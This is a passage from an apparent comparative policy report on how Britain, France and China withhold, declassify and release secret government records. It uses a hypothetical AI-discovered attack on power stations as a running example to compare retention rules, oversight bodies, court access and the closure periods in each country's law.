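For the AI report, officials' arguments about whether to warn the power companies would lose the protection of the policy exemption after 2046. The exemption for the AI company's commercial information would end in 2056. The ministry could withhold the description of the attack for as long as it could show that release would do harm, and the engineers' personal details might stay closed until 2110. Embarrassing papers therefore tend to come out before dangerous ones, which seems the right order. But the technical pages are likely to be among the last released, and other researchers would need them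 to check whether the government had been right about the danger.

Most of the exemptions that matter here are qualified, meaning that officials must also show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The exemption for information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies is normally absolute, meaning that it doesn't require this test. The Information Commissioner's office, which oversees the Act, supports a wide reading of "relates to".

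### Who can challenge the department

The Advisory Council has 18 members, including its chair, the Master of the Rolls, who is one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. It held four formal meetings in 2025-26 and considered more than 5,300 applications to retain or close records. The National Archives reports the outcomes of these applications.

| Applications in 2025-26 | To retain | To transfer closed |
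|---|---|---|
| Considered | 1,132 | 4,230 |
| Queried by the Council | 306 | 966 |
| Accepted after clarification or amendment | 201 | 689 |
| Withdrawn by the department | 9 | 63 |
| Still outstanding | 96 | 214 |

These are applications, and one can cover a whole series of records, so the number of files is probably much higher. The Council is a tougher check than it used to be. In 2013-14 it queried about 2% of applications to close records, and Allan, who sat in on a meeting, concluded that it could probe only a very small proportion. By 2025-26 it was querying 23%. Even so, departments withdrew fewer than 1% of their retention applications and about 1.5% of their closure applications after a challenge, though they amended several hundred more.

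Those low numbers are hard to interpret. Perhaps departments have learned to ask only for what they can justify. The Council may also struggle to challenge a department about the danger of a technical secret, because the department knows far more about it. The Council has noticed that some departments retain records whose release might harm international relations, while others transfer similar records closed, and it has asked the Cabinet Office and the FCDO to resolve the inconsistency.

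The Council also weighs the public interest, in panels of three members, when The National Archives proposes to refuse a request for a closed record under a qualified exemption. These panels considered 680 cases in 2025-26 and seriously challenged 68, most often over international relations. As a result, the archive opened six records in full and 13 in part.

A requester who is still refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. Only this route lets an outsider overrule a department rather than just advise it, although ministers keep a rarely used veto. It covers records that departments have retained as well as those in the archive. But it is slow and laborious, and it doesn't cover files that MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the special forces hold themselves, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to them. If GCHQ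 rather than the ministry owned the AI report, a journalist couldn't complain to the Commissioner about a refusal.

Records can also go the other way. The archive's re-closure panel handled 530 cases in 2025, down from 684 the year before.

### Hanslope Park

All these checks depend on a department telling someone that a record exists. Each year, public bodies report how many records they hold past the deadline. The National Archives' *Information Management Report* counts overdue records as lawful if a retention approval covers them and as breaches of the Public Records Act if none does. A body can't report files it has forgotten, and in 2014 some departments had a poor idea of what they held. The culture department had at least 45,000 old records without reliable dates, and the tax authority told Allan's review that it might have considerably more records than it could identify.

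The most serious known failure involved Hanslope Park, a secure government site in Buckinghamshire. As British colonies became independent, officials shipped some of the colonial administrations' files to Britain, and the Foreign Office kept them for decades. The files came to light in 2011, during a lawsuit against the British government by Kenyans who said the colonial authorities had tortured them in the 1950s. That May the Foreign Secretary promised to make them available, and he later appointed the historian Tony Badger to oversee their release. By November 2013 the Foreign Office had transferred 20,000 files, according to Allan.

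Allan attributed the episode to "confusion over the status of these files", but the law looks fairly clear on this point. The National Archives' *PRA FAQs* explains that public records include those "of or held in any government department", so it shouldn't have mattered that a governor in Nairobi had created them. But the Advisory Council examines applications, and it can't query one that no one has made. A freedom of information request wouldn't have helped much either unless the officials answering it knew to search that store. The system for releasing old records failed completely here, and the files came out only because of a lawsuit by people who had good reason to believe they existed.

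The 20,000 files were also a small part of what the Foreign Office kept outside its normal filing system. In 2014 it held some 600,000 more, including other colonial papers, wartime records and about 270,000 files from the British administration of Hong Kong. It planned to review 6,000 of these "special collections" a year. At that rate they would take a century, so its plan to finish all but the Hong Kong files by 2027 presumably relied on examining many files only lightly. The Hong Kong files would follow by 2047. Dealing with the colonial files had already taken reviewers away from ordinary ones, which is partly why the department missed the deadlines for the 20-year rule.

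Other departments told Allan they feared finding more forgotten files as they searched, and he recommended a full audit. Ten years later, the Ministry of Defence still warned that its older records "may continue to be found".

Forgotten files from AI work would probably be digital. Allan found that almost all departments had struggled with their electronic filing systems, and that official inquiries had run into gaps and poor indexing. The AI report might be easy enough to find in 2046, but the test logs and the code that produced them could be on a contractor's server, under a project name that nobody at the ministry recognises. The ministry won't have to ask anyone's permission to keep these files if they never appear on its list of records.

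## How France lifts defence secrecy and opens its archives

In France, unlike in Britain, a classification stamp is almost enough to make disclosure a crime, because information becomes a defence secret when officials classify it. French law also sets an end date for most defence secrets, while British law does not. Since the summer of 2021, a document's classification has lapsed automatically on the day the public gains a right to read it, usually 50 years after officials wrote it. The exceptions are mostly technical, and some files never open.

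### What counts as a defence secret

Article 413-9 of the Penal Code defines the *secret de la défense nationale* as processes, objects, documents, information, computer networks and data that concern national defence and that officials have classified to restrict access. Officials may classify something only if its disclosure is liable to harm national defence or could lead someone to a defence secret. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, quotes this definition and the penalties in *Association des archivistes français et autres* (2021). Someone who holds a secret because of their job and discloses, copies or destroys it faces up to seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine. If they acted through carelessness, the maximum is three years and €45,000.

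The French offence doesn't require a disclosure to be damaging. If a French ministry had run the power station test, an engineer who described the weakness in 2032 could be prosecuted even though it had been repaired, as long as the information was still classified. But the engineer would have a clearer rule to follow than a British colleague, because the French offence stops applying once the information is no longer classified.

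The working rules are in the *instruction générale interministérielle n° 1300* (IGI 1300), which the prime minister approves. France issued its first general instruction on defence secrecy in 1952, according to the Ministère de la Culture (2021). The second, in 1966, introduced three levels called Confidentiel Défense, Secret Défense and Très Secret Défense. Since 2021 there have been only two, Secret and Très Secret.

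For the first 50 years, the body that issued a document decides whether to declassify it. In September 2021, Bruno Ricard, the director of the national archives, explained that archivists would still have to approach the issuing bodies about any classified document less than 50 years old, and he wanted the procedure to be quick enough for researchers to use, according to the Conseil supérieur des archives' *Séance du 21 septembre 2021* (2021), the minutes of a national advisory council on archives. The ministry in the example could therefore declassify its AI report in 2031, when the danger had passed. If it didn't, the report could stay secret until 2076.

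### What a judge can do

A French judge investigating a crime has to ask the responsible minister to declassify a document and can't order the ministry to hand it over, because the executive controls defence secrecy. Since 1998 an independent authority, the Commission du secret de la défense nationale, has advised ministers on these requests.

Suppose people died when a power station failed in 2029, and an investigating judge wants the ministry's report from 2026. The judge sends the minister a request explaining why the report matters to the case. The minister must pass the request to the commission "without delay", which means taking only the time needed to find the documents. The commission reads them and has two months to give an opinion, which it publishes. The minister then decides, and does not have to follow the opinion. In 2024 the commission's five members were three people from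 France's senior courts, a senator and a member of the National Assembly.

The commission has to weigh the needs of justice, the rights of the defence and Parliament's power of oversight against France's international commitments, its defence capabilities and the safety of its personnel. It advises against declassification if that would endanger staff or informers. Only courts and the chairs of certain parliamentary committees can start the procedure. Journalists and historians can't start it themselves, although a court hearing their case can.

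The Commission du secret de la défense nationale handles few cases. It gave 12 opinions in 2022 and, according to its *Rapport 2024*, 16 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. Of those 11, four favoured full declassification, three favoured partial declassification and three opposed declassification. The other required no decision because the commission had already given an opinion on all the documents. Ministers followed ten of the 11 opinions. In the remaining case, about attacks on a computer system, the commission recommended partial declassification and the interior minister accepted only part of that recommendation.

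That overstates the commission's power, because a minister who keeps a document secret on its advice also counts as following it. Judges still got something in seven of 11 cases, which is more than an outsider might expect from a body that can only advise.

The delays come mostly from the ministries. In 2024 ministers took an average of 85 days to pass a request on to the commission, down from 195 the year before, while the commission took 17 days to answer. In a drug trafficking case from Martinique, the judge first wrote to the interior minister in May 2023, and the formal referral to the commission came 194 days later. The commission called delays like this one abnormal. The judge had waited almost nine months for the commission's opinion, which advised against declassification and gave no reasons.

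Even a favourable opinion from the commission can let the minister withhold what a scientist would most want to read. One opinion, from February 2024, covered two papers that the defence minister Charles Hernu sent to President Mitterrand in 1982. Another covered an air base's log from May 1994, which a judge wanted for an investigation into complicity in the Rwandan genocide. The commission counted both as recommendations for full declassification, but each let the minister withhold any technical or internal details that needed protecting. If the power station case followed that pattern, the judge investigating it might learn who had known about the weakness and when, but not how the attack worked. That would probably be enough to establish responsibility, but other researchers couldn't use it to check the test.

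### How long the archives stay closed

Public archives in France are open from the moment officials create them unless the law closes them for a time, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Observatoire des dérogations pour la transparence de l’accès aux archives*. Article L213-2 of the Heritage Code sets the closure periods. The table lists the main ones, including changes made in 2021, and is based on MSH Mondes' *Article L213-2 du code du patrimoine* (2020) and Archives d’Alsace's *Délais de communicabilité des archives publiques*.

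| Closure period | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|
| 25 years | Government deliberations, the conduct of foreign relations, currency and public credit, commercial and industrial secrets, tax and customs investigations |
| 50 years | Defence secrets, the state's fundamental interests in foreign policy, state security, public security, people's safety |
| 75 years | Criminal investigations by the police, and court cases |
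| 100 years | Documents that could endanger identifiable people involved in intelligence work |
| Permanent | Information that would help someone design, make, use or locate weapons of mass destruction |

The period runs from the date of the document or, if it is part of a file, from the date of the file's newest document. Adding a page in 2031 to a defence file from 2026 therefore delays its opening from 2076 to 2081. A file in the 100-year category opens 25 years after the death of the person concerned if that comes sooner, according to a guide from the Département de Vaucluse.

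In the example, ministers' discussions about whether to warn the power companies would open in 2051 if nobody had classified them, and so would the AI company's commercial secrets. The classified report would open in 2076. A document that identified an intelligence officer who had worked on the test, and could endanger that officer, might stay closed until 2126.

France makes people wait much longer than Britain does for an ordinary defence file, but French officials find it harder to extend the wait. A British department can keep renewing its permission to retain a record, while a French archivist normally needs only to check the file's date. The French system is therefore better for a historian in 2076 but worse for anyone who wants to know in 2046 whether the government handled the AI test properly.

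### Early access and the Algerian war

Anyone can ask to see a closed record before it is due to open. The culture ministry handles several thousand such requests a year from researchers, students, genealogists and people trying to prove a legal right. Since July 2021, directors of local archives have been able to approve requests for the records they hold, but only the central archives service can refuse one, according to Archives de France's *Un an d’actualités juridiques* (2021). This seems sensible because it makes approval the easier decision for a local archivist.

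An individual exemption gives one applicant access to records, while a general exemption opens a group of records to everyone. The archives administration can grant a general exemption only if the body that produced the records agrees. An applicant whose request is refused can go to an administrative court, which reviews the refusal in full. The judge may examine the document and, if it is classified, order a referral to the secrecy commission.

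To see a classified file less than 50 years old, a researcher needs an exemption, and the issuing body must also declassify the documents. If a researcher asked for the AI report in 2040, the ministry that ran the test could block either decision.

France's war in Algeria ended in 1962, so the 50-year closures on its records had expired by about 2012. Many files remained hard to see, because some were still classified and police and court files were closed for 75 years. The government used general exemptions to open records on people who had disappeared during the war, and by September 2021 it had issued two orders and published a guide to the sources. At that month's meeting of the Conseil supérieur des archives, the historian Sylvie Thénault asked what was still closed. Jean-Charles Bédague, a senior official at Archives de France, replied that the 75-year rule still applied to the police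 and court files. Opening those in the national archives would need the agreement of the justice and interior ministries.

The exemption that opened police and court files at first left out those about people who had been minors at the time. An order published in August 2023 removed that exception, according to the Conseil supérieur des archives (2023). An order in January 2023 had already opened the archives of Maurice Papon, the Paris police chief during the war, as the Conseil recorded at an earlier meeting (Conseil supérieur des archives, 2023).

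General exemptions can also open records much sooner. In 2021 France opened records on Rwanda from 1990 to 1994, then about 30 years old, after a commission of historians had studied France's role there. No French rule requires a ministry to agree to an exemption, and these cases concerned events that a president had already chosen to confront. A ministry whose AI test had gone wrong might take longer to agree.

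### The dispute over old stamps

The 2008 archive law gave the public a right to read most defence secrets after 50 years. But in November 2011 the prime minister approved a version of the instruction IGI 1300 that required officials to declassify a document, however old, before anyone could read it. According to a question that the member of parliament Untermaier put to the prime minister, *Limitation de l'accès aux archives publiques* (2021), archives widely ignored this requirement for years, until they were ordered to apply it in early 2020. A new version of the instruction confirmed the requirement in November 2020.

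Archivists then had to get old papers declassified one at a time and physically mark each one. This applied to harmless notes from the 1950s as well as weapon designs. Le Monde's *Guerre de tranchées sur l’accès* (2021) opens with Maurice Vaïsse, an eminent historian on a mission for the United Nations, arriving at the defence archives near Paris with a letter from the foreign minister that he thought would get him into the classified files. Some historians accused people in the government of deliberately trying to hide France's role in the Algerian war, according to Times Higher Education's *French historians ‘being shut out of state archives’* (2021).

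In replies published by the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that the difficulties came from the Penal Code as it had stood since 1994, and that the instruction added nothing to existing law. The Code gives this argument some support. Under article 413-9, anything officials have classified is a secret, with no expiry date. Article 413-10 punishes the person who holds a secret for showing it to someone who isn't cleared. An archivist who handed over a 60-year-old file still stamped as classified could reasonably have worried about committing a crime. But if the government was right, the 50-year rule in the Heritage Code meant very little, because a ministry could keep a file closed simply by not declassifying it.

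In June 2020 a group of archivists and historians asked the prime minister to repeal the rule. They included the French archivists' association, an association of university historians, and an association named after Josette Audin and Maurice Audin, a mathematician who disappeared during the Algerian war. The prime minister didn't reply, which counted as a refusal in French law, so they sued in September. They sued again in January 2021 over the new version. They argued that only Parliament could restrict access to archives, and that the instruction gave officials no deadline for declassifying anything and no list of grounds for refusing. *Secret défense, la bataille des archives* (2021), from the French human rights group LDH, added that the European Court of Human Rights treats access to information of public interest as part of freedom of expression.

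The court heard the case on 16 June. Its *rapporteur public*, a member of the court who recommends how it should rule, called for an end to the requirement. In Collectif « Accès aux archives publiques »'s *Le rapporteur public du Conseil d’État désavoue le gouvernement* (2021), the challengers described his language as extremely severe. On 2 July the Conseil d’État annulled that part of the 2020 instruction. It held that, apart from information about weapons of mass destruction, classified archives become available as of right after 50 or 100 years, even if nobody has declassified them. The archives stopped applying the requirement that day.

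The judges based their decision entirely on the wording of article L213-2 and didn't examine the challengers' other arguments. They also declined to ask the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks laws against the constitution, whether the Penal Code could lawfully let classification last for ever. The Conseil had approved the relevant articles in 2011, and the judges saw no reason to reopen the matter. The historians had therefore won on the wording of a statute, which Parliament could change and did change within a month.

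### The law of 30 July 2021

President Macron had asked for new legislation in March 2021, before the court ruled. The government put the archive provisions into a bill on terrorism and intelligence. The National Assembly gave the bill final approval on 22 July, and Macron signed it on 30 July, the day the Conseil constitutionnel issued its decision on it.

Article 25 of *Loi no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021) removes the conflict between the two codes. A document's classification now ends automatically on the date the Heritage Code gives the public a right to see it. Files closed for 75 years, such as police investigations, lose their classification after 50 years but stay closed to the public. An archivist who grants early access to a 60-year-old police file no longer has to get it declassified first.

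The same article allows some documents to stay closed for longer than 50 years. The table combines the law's two entries for the intelligence services.

| What the document concerns | When the longer closure ends |
|---|---|
| Technical characteristics of military sites, civil nuclear facilities, large dams, French embassies and consulates, or prisons | When a published act records that the site, the relevant part of it, or others with similar characteristics are no longer used for that purpose |
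| Technical design and operating procedures of military equipment on a list that the defence minister revises every year | When the armed forces stop using the equipment |
| Operational procedures or technical capabilities of certain intelligence services | When they lose their operational value |
| Organisation, use and protection of the nuclear deterrent | When the information loses its operational value |

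The intelligence entries apply to France's six main services, including its foreign and domestic agencies, and to others that the government names by decree. The defence minister told the National Assembly that the government would name only two others. Archives de France also points out that documents in these categories don't have to be classified, as long as releasing them would harm an interest that the 50-year rule protects, such as defence or public security.

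The Conseil constitutionnel accepted these extensions but limited them with two interpretations. A site counts as closed once it has physically closed, even if no published act records it. More importantly, officials can't keep a document closed beyond the basic 50 years if its release would reveal nothing new. If a laboratory anywhere published the same attack on power stations in 2040, the French ministry could still keep that part of its file closed for the full 50 years, but it would struggle to do so after 2076.

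For most AI work, the extensions probably matter less than the first 50 years of closure. A training method or set of model weights from 2026 will almost certainly have lost its operational value by 2076. The power station report is a harder case, because the attack may depend on the layout and control systems of a particular nuclear plant. Such plants can run for decades, and the report would stay closed if other plants with similar characteristics were still running, even after the AI model had become obsolete.

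Parliament also wrote transitional rules. Bédague told the archives council that nobody had intended to close records that were already accessible. The law protects papers whose 50 years had already run out, provided that officials had never classified them or had formally declassified them. It also protects collections opened by an earlier general exemption. But it doesn't mention old papers that were still classified, which the court had just opened. If one of these described the design of equipment still in service, for example, then on the wording of the law the public had a right to read it for about four weeks in July 2021 and then lost that right.

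France had done something similar before, on a larger scale. The 2008 archive law raised the closure period for police investigations from 60 years to 75 without transitional rules, so it temporarily closed files that had been open. The French Parliament thus re-closed a whole category of files at once, whereas in Britain a panel considers re-closure record by record.

### For and against the law

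Bédague presented the government's case that the 2008 law had been careless. Except for prison plans, the law could not protect technical information that was still dangerous after 50 years, such as the plan of a working nuclear power station. Archivists in the central government had found this gap. Once a French record is open, the archive must show it to anyone who asks, whatever their reasons, and a reader can put it on the internet.

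He described the new categories as very narrow and limited to technical matters. A report of what an informer told an intelligence officer doesn't normally explain how they communicated, so it would open after 50 years. Files on the methods the army used to watch and interrogate Algerians would open too, because those methods had lost their operational value long ago. Instructions for making explosives from shop-bought products might stay closed. The Sénat's *L’essentiel sur… l’article 19 du projet de loi* (2021), a committee's summary of the bill, likewise describes the task as reconciling free access to archives, which the constitution protects, with the state's fundamental interests.

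Céline Guyon, the president of the archivists' association, disputed the claim that the law had opened any records, because the court had already done that four weeks earlier. She accepted that negotiations between the ministries and the challengers had narrowed the categories since the first draft. She objected mainly to the missing dates. Archivists used to work out for themselves when a record opened, but the period for the extended categories is now indefinite, and the body that produced the document can effectively decide when it ends. An explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale had also pointed out that the bill set no maximum for the extra delay.

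Other members of the archives council objected to how the government had made the changes. The historian Annette Wieviorka thought archives deserved their own law, and noted that the armed forces minister had defended this bill in Parliament without the culture minister present. Wladimir Susanj, a trade union representative, called the changes a step backwards for democracy. Bédague answered that the government had needed to act quickly and had used the bill that was available.

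The law is a clear improvement for most researchers on what they faced in 2020. It is worse than the earlier law as the court had just interpreted it, for the reason Guyon gives. A court can review a claim that a procedure still has operational value, but the intelligence service has seen the document and the person challenging the claim hasn't. The list of military equipment is a better model. The minister has to revise it every year, so the public can see when an item is removed, and protection for the related papers should then end. No such list exists for intelligence methods, and a public one would be hard to write without revealing some of them.

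### Files that never open

Article L213-2 permanently closes records that could spread information for designing, making, using or locating nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In 2021 Parliament added radiological weapons. The closure also covers "any other weapons having direct or indirect destructive effects of a comparable level". The phrase names no technology, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers an AI system.

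This closure is much stricter than the others. A paper on how France protects its nuclear missiles can be opened once the information loses its operational value, but a paper that would help someone build a warhead can't, even if the design is a century old. Automatic declassification never applies to such a paper, because it takes effect only when the public gains a right to see the document, and the public never gains that right here. The law also includes no test of whether opening the record would serve the public interest. The closure can affect historians who aren't studying weapon design, because files on subjects such as France's nuclear tests in the Pacific may contain technical details alongside medical and political ones.

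A permanent ban is easier to defend for weapon designs than for most secrets. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, so an old design could still help a group that has none. The word "locating" is harder to justify on those grounds, because a map of France's warhead storage sites in 1965 doesn't show where the warheads are now.

### Since 2021

On 9 August 2021 the government approved a revised IGI 1300, which follows the new law. It requires the archive administrations to review how they apply the extended closures and how they handle requests for early access to the documents. They report to an interministerial committee, and Bédague promised that the archives council would hear the results. Without such a review, an unjustified extension would be visible only to the person whose request it blocks.

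More evidence has been published about what has opened than about what has stayed closed. *Des Archives en France*, Archives de France's report on 2021, credits the law with opening hundreds of thousands of documents, though Guyon would credit the court. Readers already found classified papers easier to consult in September 2021. The Papon and Algerian orders of 2023 suggest ministries have been willing to go further for historical records.

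Classified documents still within their closure period are difficult to get, even with a court's help. In March 2024 the Paris administrative court, hearing an appeal by someone who had been refused early access, asked the armed forces minister to declassify the documents. The minister took eight weeks to pass the request to the secrecy commission, which advised against declassification on 19 June. The minister followed that advice two days later, and the court had to decide the appeal with the documents still classified.

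## How China sets and ends state secrets

Chinese officials must choose an end point for each secret when they classify it, and the secrecy should end automatically at that point. The usual maximum is 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the secret's level, whereas a French defence secret normally lasts for up to 50 years at any level. On paper, China's system is the fastest of the three, but officials can extend a secret in several ways, and outsiders have almost no means of checking whether one has ended on time.

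### What counts as a state secret

China passed its Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. The current version took effect on 1 May 2024, and JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation updated in March 2026, still lists it as the latest. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) prints the Chinese texts of 2010 and 2024 side by side. Both define a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that officials have designated by legal procedure, and that for a certain time only certain people may know. Because the definition includes a time limit, in principle a Chinese state secret can't last for ever.

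The law names six fields in which secrets can arise: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and national security and criminal investigation. A seventh category covers anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, the body that supervises official secrecy, decides to add. Information in any of these categories counts as a state secret if leaking it might harm the country's security or interests. Political parties' secrets also count if they meet this test. The American law firm WilmerHale notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the revision kept the original, broad definition.

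Officials classify information using detailed lists for each field rather than applying these categories directly. The secrecy administration writes the lists, alone or with the relevant ministry, and the Central Military Commission writes those for the armed forces. Each list sets out the types of secret, their levels, the longest terms allowed and who may know them. The administration's classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), forbid officials to choose a higher or lower level than the list gives, which should limit the habit of overclassifying to be safe. The lists only have to be given to the people concerned, and a list can itself be secret, so someone outside the government may be unable to find out what is secret in their own field.

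| Level | Harm a leak would cause | Usual maximum term | Who can normally classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Highly secret (*jimi*) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city bodies |
| Secret (*mimi*) | Some harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and city bodies |

These bodies can authorise others to classify, generally for up to five years. An organisation can apply for this authority if it often produces secrets, which the secrecy administration defines as producing an average of at least six a year over the last three years. An organisation that only works with someone else's secret needs no authority of its own, and its documents take the level and term of the original.

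Suppose a ministry in Beijing had run the power station test in 2026. The official who handled the work would propose a level, a term and a list of readers, and a designated senior colleague would approve them. If the ministry's list put such findings at the middle level, the cover could carry the words for "highly secret", a star and "20 years". The term would run from the report's date to 2046.

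If a new kind of AI finding isn't on any list, the State Council, China's cabinet, requires officials to classify it provisionally and report it within ten working days, under *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), its regulations for carrying out the law. The secrecy administration then has ten working days to decide, so a gap in the lists doesn't leave a new technology unprotected for long.

### How a secret is supposed to end

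A secret with a fixed term should become declassified when the term ends. If officials forgot to set a term, date or condition, and gave no written notice of a term, the secrecy administration applies the usual maximum term for the secret's level, unless other rules say otherwise. In Britain, a forgotten SECRET marking has no such default end date.

Officials must also declassify information promptly, even before its term ends, once it is no longer on the list or its disclosure would do no harm. Under the 2010 law they reviewed their secrets "regularly", but since 2024 they have had to do so every year. The body that classified the information normally makes the decision, but its superior can make it instead. If the power companies repaired their systems in 2031, the ministry's next annual review should end the AI report's secrecy 15 years early. Officials can also declassify information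 by formally publishing it.

The government presented annual review as a way to make information easier to use. An official explanation that Mengcheng county reposted as *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024) says this requires prompt declassification. The Chinese scholars Bi and Li (2015) had already argued in *论解密权的行使与控制* that the law needs to control officials' discretion over declassification so that officials declassify promptly and accurately.

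The 2024 law adds a penalty for neglecting these reviews, but only when the neglect has serious consequences, and keeping a report secret for ten years too long rarely has visible ones. Releasing a report too early might cause a leak, and the official can be prosecuted if the mistake amounts to a crime. The 2025 rules list both wrongful declassification and failure to declassify as grounds for discipline, but an official will probably still find it safer to leave an old file classified.

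Outsiders can't easily tell how often Chinese officials declassify secrets. Each organisation must tell the local secrecy administration every year what it has classified and declassified, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the figures. Britain publishes the number of applications to withhold old records, and France publishes the opinions of its secrecy commission, but readers in China have no comparable figures to check whether secrets expire as the rules require.

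### How a secret can last longer

The classifying body can extend a term, but must decide to do so before the term ends. Since 2024 it has also had to set the secrecy level again and decide again who may read the information, which at least makes officials reconsider the whole classification. If the extension would take the total past the maximum in the field's list of secrets, the central body that wrote the list has to approve it, and has 30 days to answer. Neither the law nor the 2025 rules limit the number of extensions. The approving body may have its own reasons to keep the information secret, since the ministry responsible for a field helps to write that field's list.

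The wording of the expiry rule also changed. Under the draft law of October 2023, a secret would be declassified automatically when its term ended if nobody had decided to extend it. Legislators removed the words about extension, so under the final text a secret is declassified when its term ends. The secrecy administration then put a similar condition into its 2025 rules, under which a secret with a fixed term expires if the body that classified it has reviewed it and has not extended it. Read strictly, this could leave the status of a secret unresolved if nobody reviewed it. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the law, which ranks above the administration's rules, but an archivist holding another ministry's old report might well wait for confirmation. The rules don't mention a review when officials have set a specific date for declassification, or a condition that has since been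 met.

Officials can set a condition for ending secrecy when they can't settle on a term. For the AI report, the condition might be that every vulnerable control system has been replaced. The 2025 rules require a condition to be clear, specific and reasonable. A well-chosen one could end secrecy sooner than a date would, since a condition tied to a rival's progress, for example, might be met within months. But a condition might also never be met. The replacement programme might stop at 98% of power stations, and the default terms of 10, 20 and 30 years don't apply to a secret that has a condition. For the secrecy to end, officials would then have to notice at an annual review that it had lost its purpose.

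Secrets last longest when the lists mark them as "long-term". The law allows other rules to override the usual maximums, and the 2025 rules use this to let a list set an indefinite term. Officials can't set an indefinite term unless the list provides for one. When it does, they can't shorten the term, and they need approval from the central body that wrote the list before they can declassify the secret. The expiry rule therefore does little to open the secrets that the government most wants to keep. It is hard to establish how many categories are long-term, because the lists can be secret.

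### Approval before publication

The public may not get to read the report even after its secrecy ends, because the ministry must review it again before publishing it. If a different organisation holds the report and wants to publish it, the ministry has to agree. The State Council's regulations require officials to check each item before releasing it.

This review can be useful, since a declassified paper may contain personal details or other information that is still sensitive. But the 2025 rules set no deadline for the review and don't list the grounds on which the original body may refuse. A ministry could therefore let the classification of its AI report expire in 2046 and still keep the report unpublished.

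Officials who do publish a formerly secret document must remove or cover its old secrecy markings. The published copy may therefore give no sign that it was ever secret, unlike a British file, whose cover shows that it was once SECRET. This would make it hard to work out from published Chinese papers how long secrets usually last.

### What changed between 2010 and 2024

Article 3 of the 2024 law puts secrecy work under the Communist Party's leadership, which the general provisions of the 2010 law didn't mention. It also makes a central Party-led body responsible for strategy, major policies and coordination. An official quoted in China Daily's *Revision of Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) presented the Party's unified leadership as one of the revision's main points. Provinces have followed, and Henan's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, puts each area's secrecy work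 under a local leadership body that takes guidance from the one above it.

This probably formalised an existing arrangement more than it created a new one, but it makes the purpose of secrecy harder to separate from the interests of the ruling party. *保守国家秘密,没有 “局外人”* (Ren, 2026), an article for national security education day, lists the Party's long-term hold on power first among the things that secrecy protects, ahead of national security. An official who shared that view might think it dangerous to reveal a failed AI test even after engineers had fixed the technical problem.

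The 2024 law also introduced "work secrets", which is information that officials produce or obtain in their work and that isn't a state secret but would have some adverse effect if disclosed. The October 2023 draft had described the effect more narrowly, as hindering an organisation's normal work or harming national security or the public interest. Central ministries decide what counts in their own fields and report their lists to the secrecy administration. The law leaves most of the details to separate rules.

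Foreign companies worried about work secrets because the category is so vague, but Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it mainly applies to government staff. The law supports that reading because it requires state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets to protect work secrets, and the State Council's regulations provide for disciplining the people responsible for serious leaks. The bigger problem for reversibility is that neither the law nor the regulations set a level or a maximum term for work secrets. Nothing in them prevents the ministry from treating its AI report as a work secret after the report stops being a state secret.

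The law now also requires organisations to protect data that amount to a state secret when combined. The location of one transformer may be harmless, but a complete map of a country's transformers could help someone attack the power grid. Under the 2025 rules, if a combined set reaches a certain precision or scale, meets the legal definition of a secret and isn't on any list, its holder must first protect it and then ask the responsible central body for a decision. The rules don't give a figure for precision or scale.

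The government justified these changes by saying that computers have made leaks easier. *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (Cao, 2024) quotes the secrecy administration as saying, "Managing State secrets has become increasingly difficult." Officials gave a similar reason for the July 2024 regulations, describing the risks of leaks and theft as more varied and better hidden (China Daily, *New regulations to help protect State secrets*, 2024). This is a fair argument for a rule on combined data, since someone can now assemble thousands of harmless records in an afternoon. But such a rule also makes it harder to predict what counts as secret, because a researcher may break it by adding one more record to a collection.

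The law became stricter for people who leave secret work, too. They can't take certain jobs during a cooling-off period, whose length their organisation sets. The 2024 text added limits on foreign travel during that period and an explicit duty to keep protecting secrets after it ends. The regulations require people to attend a reminder talk, sign a pledge and hand back any documents and devices before they leave. They also can't use what they know to provide services or make money. The secrecy administration's head told Xinhua, in *《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》文字解读* (2024), that the revision added detail on staff requirements and on protecting staff rights. Under the revised law, people whose legal rights are harmed because of secrecy are to receive benefits or compensation. Dang, in *China rolls out strict new measures for government sector*, emphasised the tighter screening and travel restrictions.

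The duty after the cooling-off period covers state secrets, so it should end once the information is no longer secret. In that respect the Chinese rule is looser than the British rule for intelligence officers, who can commit a crime by repeating something harmless. An engineer who worked on the AI test could, in principle, talk about it once the ministry had declassified it. But the ministry only has to notify the people on its current list of readers, so an engineer who left in 2029 might not hear that the report had been declassified in 2031. The engineer would be safest staying silent until 2046, and even then couldn't be sure that nobody had extended the term.

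### Who settles an argument about secrecy

Under the State Council's regulations, a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, can object to a classification. It first raises the objection with the body that made the decision. If it gets no answer or disagrees with the answer, it can take the objection to the secrecy administration. Provincial offices handle most lower-level secrets, and the national office handles everything marked top secret or classified by central ministries. Until they decide, everyone must protect the information at the highest level any side has claimed.

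An AI company doing secret work for the ministry might be able to use this procedure, because it would be an organisation that handles state secrets, but a journalist, historian or independent researcher couldn't. In theory, a citizen could report a document they suspect was classified without good reason, since that breaches the secrecy rules. The complaint would go to the secrecy administration, and the regulations don't give the citizen a right to see the document.

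In criminal cases over suspected leaks, investigators and courts ask the secrecy administration to decide whether information is a state secret, and at what level. It has 30 days to answer and can take another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts. The law doesn't provide for a court to replace that answer with its own.

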